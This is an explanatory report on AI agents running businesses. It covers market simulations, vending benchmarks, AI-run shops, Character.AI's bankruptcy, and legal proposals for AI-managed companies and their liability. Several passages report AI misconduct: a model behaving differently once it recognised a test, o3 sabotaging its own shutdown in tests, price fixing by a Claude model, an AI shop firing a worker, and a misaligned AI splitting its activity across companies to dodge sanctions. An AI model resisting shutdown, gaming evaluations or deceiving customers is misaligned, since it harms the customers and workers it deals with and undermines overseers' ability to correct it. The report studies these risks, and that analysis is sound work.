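Suppose a client has a budget of $100 for a job. One agent has a reputation of 0.8 out of 1 and bids the full $100. A second agent with a reputation of 0.6 scores higher only if it bids less than about $65. The simulation then adds a little randomness, so the agent with the higher score doesn't always get the job.

Chiu and colleagues compared a simulated market that kept winning bids secret with one that revealed them after each round. Across many variants, the average winning bid was 71% of the client's budget when winning bids were secret and 61% when they were revealed. On average, agents also trained less when winning bids were revealed. When pay depended on the quality of the work, agents usually trained more, and the simulation's measure of clients' average benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66.

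Human freelancers also bid lower when they can see each other's prices, but they have to earn a living. The agents in this market have no expenses, so they can keep cutting prices without running out of money. Real AI agents would have to pay for computing power, and those that bid below this cost would eventually fail. Because the simulation leaves out this cost, it can't show which agents would survive a price war.

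One agent can also do several jobs at once, so those with the best reputations can take much of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every agent gets the same amount and approaches 1 if one agent gets everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills to specialize in. The agents in this part of the study acted at random, so work can become concentrated even if the winners have no better strategy than the losers.

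In another part, eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies, so an equal share would have been about 10% of the market. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 15.0% by bidding low, and the least successful, Llama 4 Maverick, got 3.7%.

Agents that run on the same model can also perform differently. In markets where every language-model agent used GPT-5, those prompted to consider their own skills, their rivals and their long-term plans got 14.3% of the work on average. Agents given one standard prompt averaged 9.7%, and those given another averaged 9.3%. Market competition could therefore still favor some AI-run companies over others if they all used the same model, as long as they gave it different instructions.

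### What happens to the losers

| Experiment | Who buys | What counts as success | What happens to the loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | People | What customers will pay for a game | The designer gets a smaller bonus |
| El and Zou | Simulated customers | Comparisons won | The researchers discard the pitch and keep the model |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A demand formula | Bank balance after a year | The run ends if the AI misses the fee for more than ten days in a row |
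| Vending-Bench Arena | A demand formula | Each agent's own bank balance | The agent finishes the year with less money |
| AI-Work | A scoring rule | Income from jobs | The agent keeps bidding |

Only Vending-Bench has anything like bankruptcy, and no winner in these experiments takes over a loser's premises, equipment or workers. The experiments measure differences in success that could lead to competitive selection in a real economy, but they don't include the selection itself. For example, a designer whose games sell badly in one study doesn't make fewer games in the next.

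Arena agents may expect the losers to be removed. In a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt threatened to shut down agents that earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a page about the company's safety tests. Carden argued that the prospect of failure makes people more careful with money. That prospect might also make an AI more willing to cheat, and comparing games with and without the threat could show which effect is stronger. But researchers can't learn from the threat alone how a market changes after the losers leave.

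Outside the simulation, developers decide which models to replace. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped fixing prices and earned less than Opus 5, so Anthropic evidently didn't choose its new model by simulated bank balance alone. Selection by developers is closer to the breeding that Boudry and Friederich describe than to selection by a market.

### What simulated customers can't show

*AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that similar tests of AI sellers also judge them mainly by how much money they make. But a higher balance can come from better service or from worse treatment of customers. For example, if a customer pays $2.50 for a drink, finds the can empty, and asks for her money back, the AI ends the year $2.50 richer by refusing than by refunding her.

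A real customer who is refused a refund might buy her next drink elsewhere and warn her colleagues. Andon Labs lists the weekday, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales, but not how the machine treated earlier customers. If the simulation leaves this out, refusing refunds doesn't reduce the AI's later sales, and the test makes dishonesty look more profitable than it would be in a market where customers can respond.

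Even a perfect forecast of sales wouldn't measure human welfare. When the price of a drink rises from $2 to $2.40 and sales fall from 10 to 7, the formula doesn't distinguish between three people who drink tap water instead and three who go thirsty. It would give the same numbers if the buyers were AI-run companies and the product were computing time. An AI that learned to run a business in this simulation would learn to satisfy demand, whether or not it came from humans.

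The stated prices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment are better evidence about welfare, because real people had tried the games and could lose money by exaggerating. But the prices measure only what a minute of play was worth to the customer. They would not include the designer's pride in her work or any harm that appeared later, as it might with a game that people found hard to stop playing.

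AI systems may also behave differently when they know the customers aren't real. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench 2 as a test and recalled how the original paper modeled demand. It suspected that a supplier's failure was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it came 12th. It might be less cautious in a real shop, and a model that behaves well when it knows it is being observed might behave worse there.

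Real customers would remove some of this doubt, and Andon Labs has begun to use them. In late 2026, AI models ran 15 real online businesses for 77 hours, and all of them lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

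## AI-run businesses and AI company failures in real markets

Seventy-seven hours is too short for a business to run out of money the way the bakery did. A few AI-run shops have stayed open longer, with human customers and sometimes human employees. Companies that develop or test AI set up these shops and can keep a shop open even if it loses money.

### Shops with an AI in charge

The first well-known case was Project Vend. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the AI model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the products, set the prices, ordered from wholesalers and answered customers' messages, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves. According to Anthropic's own report, the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800 in roughly a month. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack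 of a soft drink that sold online for $15. For a while, it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

Customers could talk Claude into discounts. One pointed out that a discount for Anthropic's staff made little sense when almost every customer worked there. Claude announced that it would stop offering discounts, but started again within days. Anthropic and Andon Labs made the lasting corrections by giving the shop newer models and better software for a second phase, in which it lost money less often. In terms of the Price equation, this was a change within a firm, since the sponsors repaired the business and no rival took it over.

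Andon Labs later put AI in charge of a retail shop and of a café in Stockholm. BFM.ru's *ИИ-модель, управляющая розничным магазином, уволила работника-человека* reported in August 2026 that the shop's AI had fired a human worker. According to the same report, the results up to then suggested that AI agents couldn't manage such a business on their own. Treating workers badly normally hurts a business, but it doesn't threaten the survival of a shop whose sponsor pays the wages.

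Skyfall AI, a startup founded by former Microsoft executives, wants to test AI management on an existing business. It plans to spend $1 million on a small company that sells either software to other businesses or goods online. An AI would replace the chief executive and oversee all the main parts of the business, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026). This was still a plan in July 2026, so there are no profits or losses to compare with those of the shops.

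These few cases are a poor guide to how much of the economy AI already runs. We know about them because their sponsors wanted publicity. An owner whose AI runs a profitable web shop has no reason to tell her competitors, and one whose AI ruined the shop might keep quiet. Many companies also let software make some decisions, such as setting prices, while a person stays in charge. Still, Skyfall's founders bet $1 million on whether an AI can run a company, which suggests that there is no widely known example of one doing so.

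### Losses that a sponsor pays

When a sponsor pays a business's losses, the sponsor decides whether the business survives, rather than its customers. Like the state-owned enterprises that Kornai described, the business has a soft budget constraint, so it can grow as fast as a profitable rival. The sponsor may also judge it by a very different standard than customers would. For example, a research company might keep a shop that makes instructive mistakes and close one that makes a small, steady profit.

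Funding a business that loses money can be reasonable. Most new companies lose money at first, and the second baker had to buy an oven before she could sell any bread. But her bank expected to be repaid from her sales, while a company that tests AI can get its return from what it learns, even if the shop never makes a profit. Outsiders may struggle to tell which kind of backer a business has until someone stops paying.

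To really test AI management, a sponsor would have to give the business a fixed sum, charge it for running the AI, let it reinvest its profits and add no more money later. A sponsor that buys an existing company can also compare its earnings under the AI with those under the last human manager. Suppose Skyfall bought a company that had earned $150,000 a year, and it earned $90,000 a year under the AI. The AI would be the worse manager, but bankruptcy would never reveal this because the company would still be profitable. Competition might reveal it if a better-run rival took the company's customers.

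### Why nobody would fund Character.AI

Companies that sell AI have also depended on outside money. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, an app in which people chat with AI characters, lost that money in 2026 and filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12. People ran the company, but its bankruptcy shows what happens to an AI product and its users when funding ends. The company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to Koebler (2026) in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*. The following year, Google hired away its founders and licensed its technology, which McKim describes in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups* (2026) as a way of "acquiring" the company without buying it.

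The figures below come from a court declaration by Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams. 404 Media reported them, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes them. The 2026 figures are averages for January to August.

| Cost or revenue | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Compute, 2025 | $10.0 million |
| Compute, 2026 | $7.0 million |
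| Salaries and benefits, 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Subscriptions, at their peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |

Compute alone cost more in an average month of 2026 than the company had ever earned in a month. Even with its best monthly revenue and no legal bills, it would have lost about $4 million a month on compute and staff. This supports the company's statement, reported by Koebler, that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. It had tried to save money by using cheaper chips, adapting publicly available AI models instead of developing its own, and cutting staff. It also introduced advertising and in-app purchases. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

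Several families sued Character.ai, claiming their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The lawsuits cost the company money and drove away the people who might have rescued it.

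In August 2025, Character.ai hired a bank to look for buyers or investors. The bank approached about 28, and many said they were impressed by the product and its users but found "the litigation and regulatory overhang" too great. Only one made a proposal, and the company couldn't use it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, takes this account from a court declaration by the company's next banker, who was asking for a quick auction and so had a reason to stress how hard the earlier search had been.

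The company needed new money because of its losses, but couldn't find any because of the lawsuits. It might have settled the cases and carried on if it had been profitable, or found another investor despite its losses if it hadn't been sued. Koebler argues that other AI companies face similar costs, but that OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly raised more money, while Google and Meta can subsidize their AI with advertising revenue.

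Character.AI also still had about $59.4 million in cash when it filed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), enough to cover about seven months of losses at the August rate. Its managers chose the date while they still had a working product to sell, whereas the bakery's owner had no money left when she stopped paying her bills.

### Staff and creditors

By the time of the filing, 66 of the company's 86 employees had accepted jobs at Disney, including the previous chief executive. Disney expected to spend about $180 million on their pay over three years, while paying the company $20 million to license some of its technology. Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, points out that creditors have a claim only on the $20 million. Eighteen people were still on the payroll at the filing, and the company expected only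 eight to stay until the case ended.

The states' attorneys general argued that this arrangement favored Disney over other bidders, who would be buying a company without most of its staff. The U.S. Trustee also objected to the sale process. According to Stenlund (2026), in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, the judge let the process go ahead but did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former employees had negotiated to protect themselves from claims. A court can consider those releases separately later.

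Creditors might also recover more than the bakery's creditors, who got half. The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. It has $59.4 million in cash and can expect the remaining $12.5 million from Disney, which had already paid $7.5 million, and $24.7 million from the winning bidder for the app, for a total of about $97 million. Three months of losses at the August rate would use up around $25 million, and lawyers and bankers would take some of the rest. These sums are rough and leave out the largest unknown, how much the company owes to people who say it harmed them.

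### Users and people with legal claims

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Anyone who hasn't settled has to pursue the claim in the bankruptcy case, and a family seeking damages for a child's death generally has no priority over a cloud provider with an unpaid bill. Pennsylvania and Kentucky were listed among the 20 largest creditors without collateral. Insurers had reimbursed the company for some earlier settlements, so insurance may cover part of the remaining claims.

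Users have even less standing in the bankruptcy. Character.ai told the court that it didn't consider the roughly 163 million people who had ever used its app to be creditors. It planned to notify them through its blog and the app because even emailing them all would cost too much, Rijo reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). Users could still delete their accounts or download their data, according to the company's statement *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), which also warned that the app would close if nobody made a suitable bid.

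A company called Smirks and Pangs then offered $10 million for the app, provided it received users' chats without asking for their consent again (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). Dozens of states had set nine conditions for any buyer of the app and its data, but the seller's standard contract for bidders included none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). A judge could still add such conditions to the order approving the sale.

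Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction in December with a bid of $24.7 million in cash plus other benefits, worth over $32 million in total. Forty-two attorneys general objected to an unrestricted transfer of chats from about 21 million American accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai replied that the buyer wanted to run the app, not sell the data, and that no accounts of users under 18 would be transferred. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it said that all other users would keep their characters and chat histories. A hearing on the sale was scheduled for December 7 and 8.

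If the judge approves the sale, adult users will keep an app that liquidation would have closed. Users who value a companion character may care more about that than about who stores their chats. But the users' influence in the case came almost entirely from officials who answer to voters, so they would lose it if people lost their political influence.

### Poor finances or harm to users

The company was using far more computing power and labor than its users and advertisers would pay for, so judged by revenue against cost, the bankruptcy corrected an error. Even that correction is incomplete, because the app will continue under a buyer backed by an investment fund, which will become its next sponsor if the app keeps losing money.

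Character.AI made its most important safety change in November 2025, almost a year before its bankruptcy, when it stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It did so under pressure from families, regulators and legislators. The change may have hastened the company's failure by driving away some users. If so, becoming less harmful also made the company less likely to survive, which is the negative link between welfare and growth that the Price equation describes.

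The lawsuits contributed to the failure, as they did at Pan Am, so the market penalized harm to some extent. But the penalty depended on the company's weak finances, and it came from people who had noticed the harm and could sue. All of Character.AI's users were people. If a company sold only to AI-run companies, people it injured could still sue, but it would have no human users for a state to protect.

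Bankruptcy may also have removed part of the penalty. The company asked the court to let buyers take its assets free of earlier claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Before the filing, fear of those claims had put off almost every buyer. Afterwards, at least two companies competed for the app, and the leading bid more than tripled. The price was also far below the company's old valuation, which must have helped attract buyers. A higher price leaves more money for creditors, including injured people. But an investor who expects such a sale has less reason to worry about the harm a product has already done. The new owner would still be liable for any new harm it causes.

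The people and technology have mostly moved to other companies. Google has the founders and its own license. Disney would get most of the remaining staff, nine patents and a copy of the code behind the chatbots' training and safety systems. Smirks and Pangs would get the app and the finished models. Only one baker can buy a failed bakery's oven, but several companies can use the same software at once. The bankruptcy would therefore give more companies the software even if it encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, though it could also give them safety systems that work well.

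## Legal analysis of AI-run companies that can be copied

After Character.AI went bankrupt, several other companies ended up with its software. In an AI-run company, software also makes the decisions, so bankruptcy can close the company while the same software keeps running elsewhere.

A human owner who fails can start again too, but she can run only a limited number of bakeries, while one AI model can run thousands. Suppose one model runs 100 bakeries and occasionally leaves nuts off a list of ingredients. A customer of one bakery becomes seriously ill and the damages bankrupt that bakery, but the other 99 still have the fault. If a new bakery takes over the empty shop and uses the same model, it will have the fault too.

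More bankruptcies wouldn't help, because selection acts only on differences between firms. In the Price equation, a trait that all firms share has no covariance with growth. The market could still favor some of these bakeries over others, since they would differ in location, savings and the instructions they give the AI. In experiments by Chiu and colleagues, agents all running on GPT-5 won different amounts of work depending on their prompts. A bakery whose owner told the AI to check every list twice might last longer, but its survival wouldn't improve the model.

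If bakeries use different models, selection can act on the models, though slowly. Suppose half the bakeries use one model and half use another, and each year 4% of the first group and 1% of the second fail. If nobody switches models or opens a new bakery, the worse model's share falls from 50% to about 42% in ten years. Owners who knew which model was worse could all switch in a week.

One great advantage of shared software is that a repair can be copied as easily as a fault. A hundred human bakers would each have to learn to be careful about nuts, whereas the developer of a shared model could correct all 99 remaining bakeries with one update. But somebody has to notice the fault, agree that it is one and pay for the update. Repair therefore depends on someone's judgment, which bankruptcy was supposed to make unnecessary. Whether anybody has a reason to make the repair depends largely on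 who the law requires to pay for the harm.

### Software as a manager

The law treats companies as legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and go to court. In 2015, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that existing business law lets software run such a company in practice, because it separates how a company makes decisions from the people behind it. Lynn LoPucki agreed in 2018 that this was possible, but wanted to ban it. He thought companies run by algorithms would mostly be useful for crime, and worried that they would move to wherever the rules were weakest. *How to Count AIs*, which summarizes both arguments, also notes that Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human.

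Delaware may now create an exception. Its decision would matter well beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Several states recognize businesses governed by blockchain software, but Quinn writes that Delaware's proposal would specifically allow AI agents to be managers.

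The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated June 2, describes a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). An AI agent manages the AIC, which has exactly one owner, either a person or another Delaware company. The owner chooses the AI, may change its training and can close the AIC at any time. If the AIC loses its AI, the owner has to run the business and appoint a new AI within 30 days.

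The AI must record every action. Courts would presume that it knows anything it can derive from its training and intends any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A victim would therefore have less to prove about what went on inside the software.

AICs would at first exist only in a 30-month trial, in which a committee approves each application and may exempt the applicant from some state rules. During the trial, an AIC could do business only with organizations, because the draft limits tests to "counterparties" and its definition of a counterparty excludes individuals. This protects consumers from dealing with an experimental company, but it also means they could not reward or punish an AIC by choosing whether to buy from it. Some of the AIC's customers might also be AI-run companies.

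### What the owner of an AIC would owe

Under the draft, an owner wouldn't be responsible for an AIC's debts merely because he owns it. Courts also couldn't hold him liable by treating the AIC as just his tool, if it was "adequately capitalized" when it did the harm. He would still be liable if he used it for fraud or willful lawbreaking, or let it do business he should have known was outside its stated purpose.

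To be adequately capitalized, an AIC must be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its type of business. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something similar. The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or formula for it.

Suppose the minimum capital is $10 million, and an AIC with $60 million causes $100 million of harm. Under limited liability, the victim would presumably get $60 million and the owner would owe nothing more. But the draft also requires the owner to add whatever money the AIC needs to stay adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, this would make the owner add about $50 million, enough to pay the victim in full and leave the AIC with the $10 million minimum. The draft doesn't explain how the two rules fit together,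 so a court might have to decide. If creditors won, the AIC would hardly limit its owner's liability.

Even then, the duty would be worth only as much as the owner has, and the owner can be another company with limited liability and few assets. Applicants for the trial must prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves, but the draft doesn't clearly require them to stay that way. It doesn't require insurance either.

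A creditor or a state official could ask a court to dissolve an AIC that falls short of the capital test, breaks the law or acts outside its purpose. A court could therefore close an AIC that can still pay its debts, much as Aave's software liquidates a loan before the collateral is worth less than the debt. A bankrupt owner automatically stops being the owner, and an AIC without an owner has to close, so one owner's bankruptcy could shut down a whole group of AICs, including profitable ones.

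These rules apply only to the company. The trial's administrator can stop a test, and participants must be able to shut down their own AI agent, but nobody has to withdraw the same model from other companies. Participants would have to report harmful incidents to the administrator, but Quinn notes that many of the records they submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee may publish results and share records with other agencies, but it doesn't have to warn the public during the trial. If one bakery closes because its AI forgot about nuts, the owner of another bakery using the same model might never learn why.

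### Objections in Congress and a similar plan in Argentina

Supporters say the new form would make AI easier to hold accountable. Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, argue in Fortune (2026) that an AIC gives victims "a defined target" for damages. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the plan. Delaware also has an interest in it, since corporate taxes and fees provide about a third of the state's revenue (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

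On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role. He was concerned that the legal form could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, and warned that his investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. TechSpot reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, also found the protection for owners too generous and poorly justified.

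This objection is strongest for people who never chose to deal with an AIC. An AIC must tell its business partners about the owner's protection in advance, so they can ask for a guarantee or go elsewhere. Someone who is poisoned by a product that an AIC sold to a supermarket gets no such warning. As of November 19, nobody had introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature. TechSpot, citing the news site Spotlight Delaware, said it would likely be introduced in 2027.

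Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a similar idea for "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. AI agents could run these companies with little or no human involvement. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected in the same newspaper that governments shouldn't give AI agents the rights of a person in this way. According to a summary by AI Directory, he argued that such companies could be hard to control and create new political risks.

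AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues against banning AI personhood now, because when an AI causes harm on its own, it may be hard to prove that any person was at fault. An AI with legal rights and duties could be rewarded and punished directly, and it wouldn't need to be conscious to respond. But punishment works only if the AI loses something that matters for its goals, which is less certain when it has copies in other companies.

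### A-corps and the threat of insolvency

*How to Count AIs* develops the case for punishing AI directly by proposing an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People would own A-corps, and a public register would name the owners. An AI manager would hold a digital key, and the law would treat anything signed with that key as the company's own act. The manager could issue limited keys to other AIs. In a bakery, one AI might be allowed to read suppliers' prices and another to spend up to $100.

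The proposal relies on AIs needing money and computing power for almost any goal. If an A-corp harms someone and has to pay damages, its AIs have less of both, so they have a reason to be careful even if they don't care about the law. This pressure starts long before the company is insolvent.

The proposal relies on insolvency mainly to remove A-corps whose AIs have conflicting goals. If the AI managing an A-corp gives broad powers to another AI with different goals, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company soon can't pay for the computing power its AIs run on. *How to Count AIs* expects such A-corps to "die", which leaves those whose AIs work toward consistent goals. A company that consistently sought its own growth by harming people would pass this test as easily as one that consistently made good bread, so the proposal depends on courts to make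 harm expensive.

Courts can still take only what an A-corp has, so the judgment-proof problem remains. Owners would normally have limited liability, although courts could hold them responsible in some cases, for example if they gave the company too little capital. *How to Count AIs* allows for stricter rules if these prove too weak. It mentions catastrophic one-time harm as an objection but does not answer it separately.

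Copies create a further difficulty, which *How to Count AIs* illustrates with twins called Anna and Betty. If each twin is happy whenever either gets what she wants, punishing one won't deter them, so the law has to treat them as one agent. The article says its proposal can handle AIs that care about their copies "as long as those copies are contained within the same A-corp." But if ten A-corps are run by copies that share a goal, bankrupting one leaves the other nine to pursue it.

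Some evidence suggests that AI systems take copies into account. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more. This suggests that the threat of losing one company among many might affect an AI less than the threat of losing its only one. But the increase in resistance was fairly small, and no company or money was at stake in the tests.

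According to the article, few AIs would create large numbers of A-corps, because each would need registration and capital. It notes that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries, which would make its work harder. That is a good argument against expecting an AI to create millions of companies, but ten might be enough for it to avoid most liability. Under Delaware's draft, the nine additional companies would cost $9,000 a year in tax.

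*How to Count AIs* responds to the concern about gradual disempowerment by arguing that the profits from automation will go to somebody regardless, and that without A-corps they may well go to a few AI developers. Voters could tax A-corps, ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as it proved trustworthy. They could also require developers to train their models in different ways so that AIs don't all have the same goals, which would give bankruptcy and competition different goals to select among.

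But the article also suggests that an owner might do better by letting her AI spend some of the company's money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. This would deliberately create machine demand. If the arrangement made companies more profitable, competition would spread it, and owners would receive a smaller share of what their companies earned.

### Ten small companies instead of one

Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, examines what happens to liability when companies are this easy to create. He argues that owners of AI companies can split their business into many small companies at almost no cost, according to the paper's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

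A company with $60 million that causes $100 million of harm pays $60 million, and the victims bear the other $40 million. If its owner had divided the same business and capital among ten companies, the one at fault would have only $6 million to pay, and the victims would bear $94 million. The owner would keep the other nine companies and could open a tenth with the same AI.

People have split businesses into many companies to limit their liability without AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 case that *How to Count AIs* cites, a man had spread his New York taxis across ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the companies' lack of assets and insurance was not enough by itself to make him personally liable. Most owners will create only so many companies because each one needs its own accounts and somebody to manage it, but an AI could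 do that work itself.

Splitting also changes which companies do best. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an accident each year, and a precaution costing $2 million a year would cut it to 5%. The precaution prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, so it is worth the cost.

| Average cost to the owner per year | One company | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $6.0 million | $0.6 million |
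| With the precaution | $5.0 million | $2.3 million |

An owner with one company saves $1 million a year by being careful, while an owner with ten saves $1.7 million by being careless. If both reinvest their savings, competition favors care among owners with one company and carelessness among owners with ten, even though the law on damages is the same for both.

A minimum capital requirement for each company does little about this. If the minimum is $6 million, each company already meets it. To make $60 million available to the victims of any one company, the owner would need $600 million in total. Having fewer, larger companies doesn't help much either, since five companies with $12 million each would still leave $88 million unpaid.

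Splitting also weakens sanctions in Mohseni's model. In the example where aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources, liquidating one in ten of a misaligned AI's companies wouldn't stop it, even if detection were certain, because it would lose only 10%.

### Defects that strike everywhere at once

Zucca also worries that many companies will use the same model, so that one defect can cause harm in all of them at once. This undermines insurance, which works by spreading losses that happen at different times.

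Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $100 million of harm. If the accidents are unrelated, there will be about one a year, and an insurer that can pay for five a year will be unable to pay in full less than once in a thousand years. If a defect in a shared model makes all 100 companies fail together, the insurer will owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average loss is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion to cover the year when the companies fail.

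No single company can do much about such a defect, so Zucca argues that the developer's incentives matter most. He compares developers to lenders who bundle their loans and sell them to investors. These lenders keep little of the risk, so they have less reason to check their borrowers. Victims of AI are worse off than those investors because they can't put a price on the risk they bear. Regulators require lenders to keep at least 5% of the risk when they sell loans this way. Zucca notes that this rule has a different purpose, but uses it to show how far existing practice is from what AI would need.

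Suppose the 100 companies in the example have $6 million each. They can pay $600 million of the $10 billion, which leaves $9.4 billion unpaid. Better testing would cost the developer $50 million a year and prevent the defect, avoiding an average of $100 million of harm a year. The table shows what the developer would save by doing this testing.

| Share of the unpaid harm that the developer bears | Developer's average saving per year |
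|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 5% | $4.7 million |
| All of it | $94 million |

The developer has a financial reason to pay for the testing only in the last case. Zucca concludes that developers should bear nearly all the losses that the companies using their models can't pay. He thinks a developer should bear the full harm if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

The usual capital rules might not provide this incentive. Regulators often require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years. If the shared defect had a 0.4% chance of striking each year, an insurer with no money set aside for it would survive 99.6% of years, so it would pass. Halving the chance of the defect would prevent $20 million of harm a year on average, but it wouldn't lower the required capital. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules by the precautions they encourage, as well as by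 how many firms stay solvent.

### Remedies for splitting and shared defects

Zucca would treat companies under common control as one for liability and make developers pay for defects in their models. Suppose again that one owner has ten companies with $6 million each. The table compares what victims would receive if one company caused $100 million of harm and if a shared defect made all ten each cause that much. The owner's, insurer's and developer's funds are hypothetical.

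| Who pays | One company at fault | All ten at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Only the company that did the harm | $6 million | $60 million |
| All ten companies together | $60 million | $60 million |
| The companies and their owner, who has another $200 million | $100 million | $260 million |
| The companies and an insurer with $300 million | $100 million | $360 million |
| The companies and a developer with $2 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

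Treating the ten companies as one is the most direct remedy because it cancels the benefit of splitting them. To do this, courts would need to know who controls each company. An A-corp's human owners would be on public record. An AIC's certificate must name its owner, but that owner may be an LLC, and many states don't require LLCs to disclose their owners. Joint liability also doesn't address a defect shared by companies with different owners.

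Making owners pay the rest would give them a reason to watch their AIs more closely. *How to Count AIs* objects that this wouldn't deter harms the owner couldn't have prevented. But an owner who can't control what her AI does can still decide whether to use it and how many companies it runs. Full liability would discourage her from running ten risky companies, but it would also discourage some useful ones.

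Compulsory insurance reduced pollution by small oil producers in Boomhower's study, and it would work similarly for AI-run companies as long as their accidents were mostly unrelated. An insurer might also charge more for a model that most of its other customers already used, since a defect in that model could bankrupt the insurer. This would reward companies for using different models without any official deciding which models were good. But insurers would have to know which model each customer used, and competition might tempt them to ignore a disaster that was unlikely in any given year.

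Developer liability suits shared defects best, because the developer can repair every copy. A developer whose models kept causing harm would also lose money and might fail, so bankruptcy would act closer to the source of the fault. But there are far fewer developers than companies using their models, so selection among developers would have little variety to act on. A developer can also be judgment-proof, as Character.AI may prove to be, and its models can stay in use after it fails. If anyone can download and modify a model, there may be nobody left to pay for a defect or send out a repair. Courts would also have to decide whether the model or a company's own instructions caused the harm. If developers paid for both, companies would have less reason to write careful instructions.

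A more direct approach would link companies that use the same model. If one caused serious harm, the others would have to check for the same fault and stop the affected work until the developer repaired it. This wouldn't compensate the first victim, but it could prevent the next 99 cases. Under Delaware's draft, an AIC's operating agreement must describe its AI's structure, abilities and training, but the public certificate may not include this information. A register would have to make it available, at least to regulators and insurers.

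Somebody would also have to decide when two models were the same. *How to Count AIs* points out that an AI can change gradually as it receives new training, instructions and memories. Two bakeries might start with identical models and have different ones a year later, yet both might still leave nuts off the list. It would be simpler for a regulator to test each model for the known fault than to compare the software, but the test would miss related faults nobody had thought of.

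Such a rule would become more useful, but also harder to enforce, as more companies shared a model. If all of a city's bakeries used the faulty model, stopping them would leave the city without bread. Officials might let the bakeries keep operating, as officials in West Virginia did when they avoided a claim that could have bankrupted the state's main insurer of coal cleanup.
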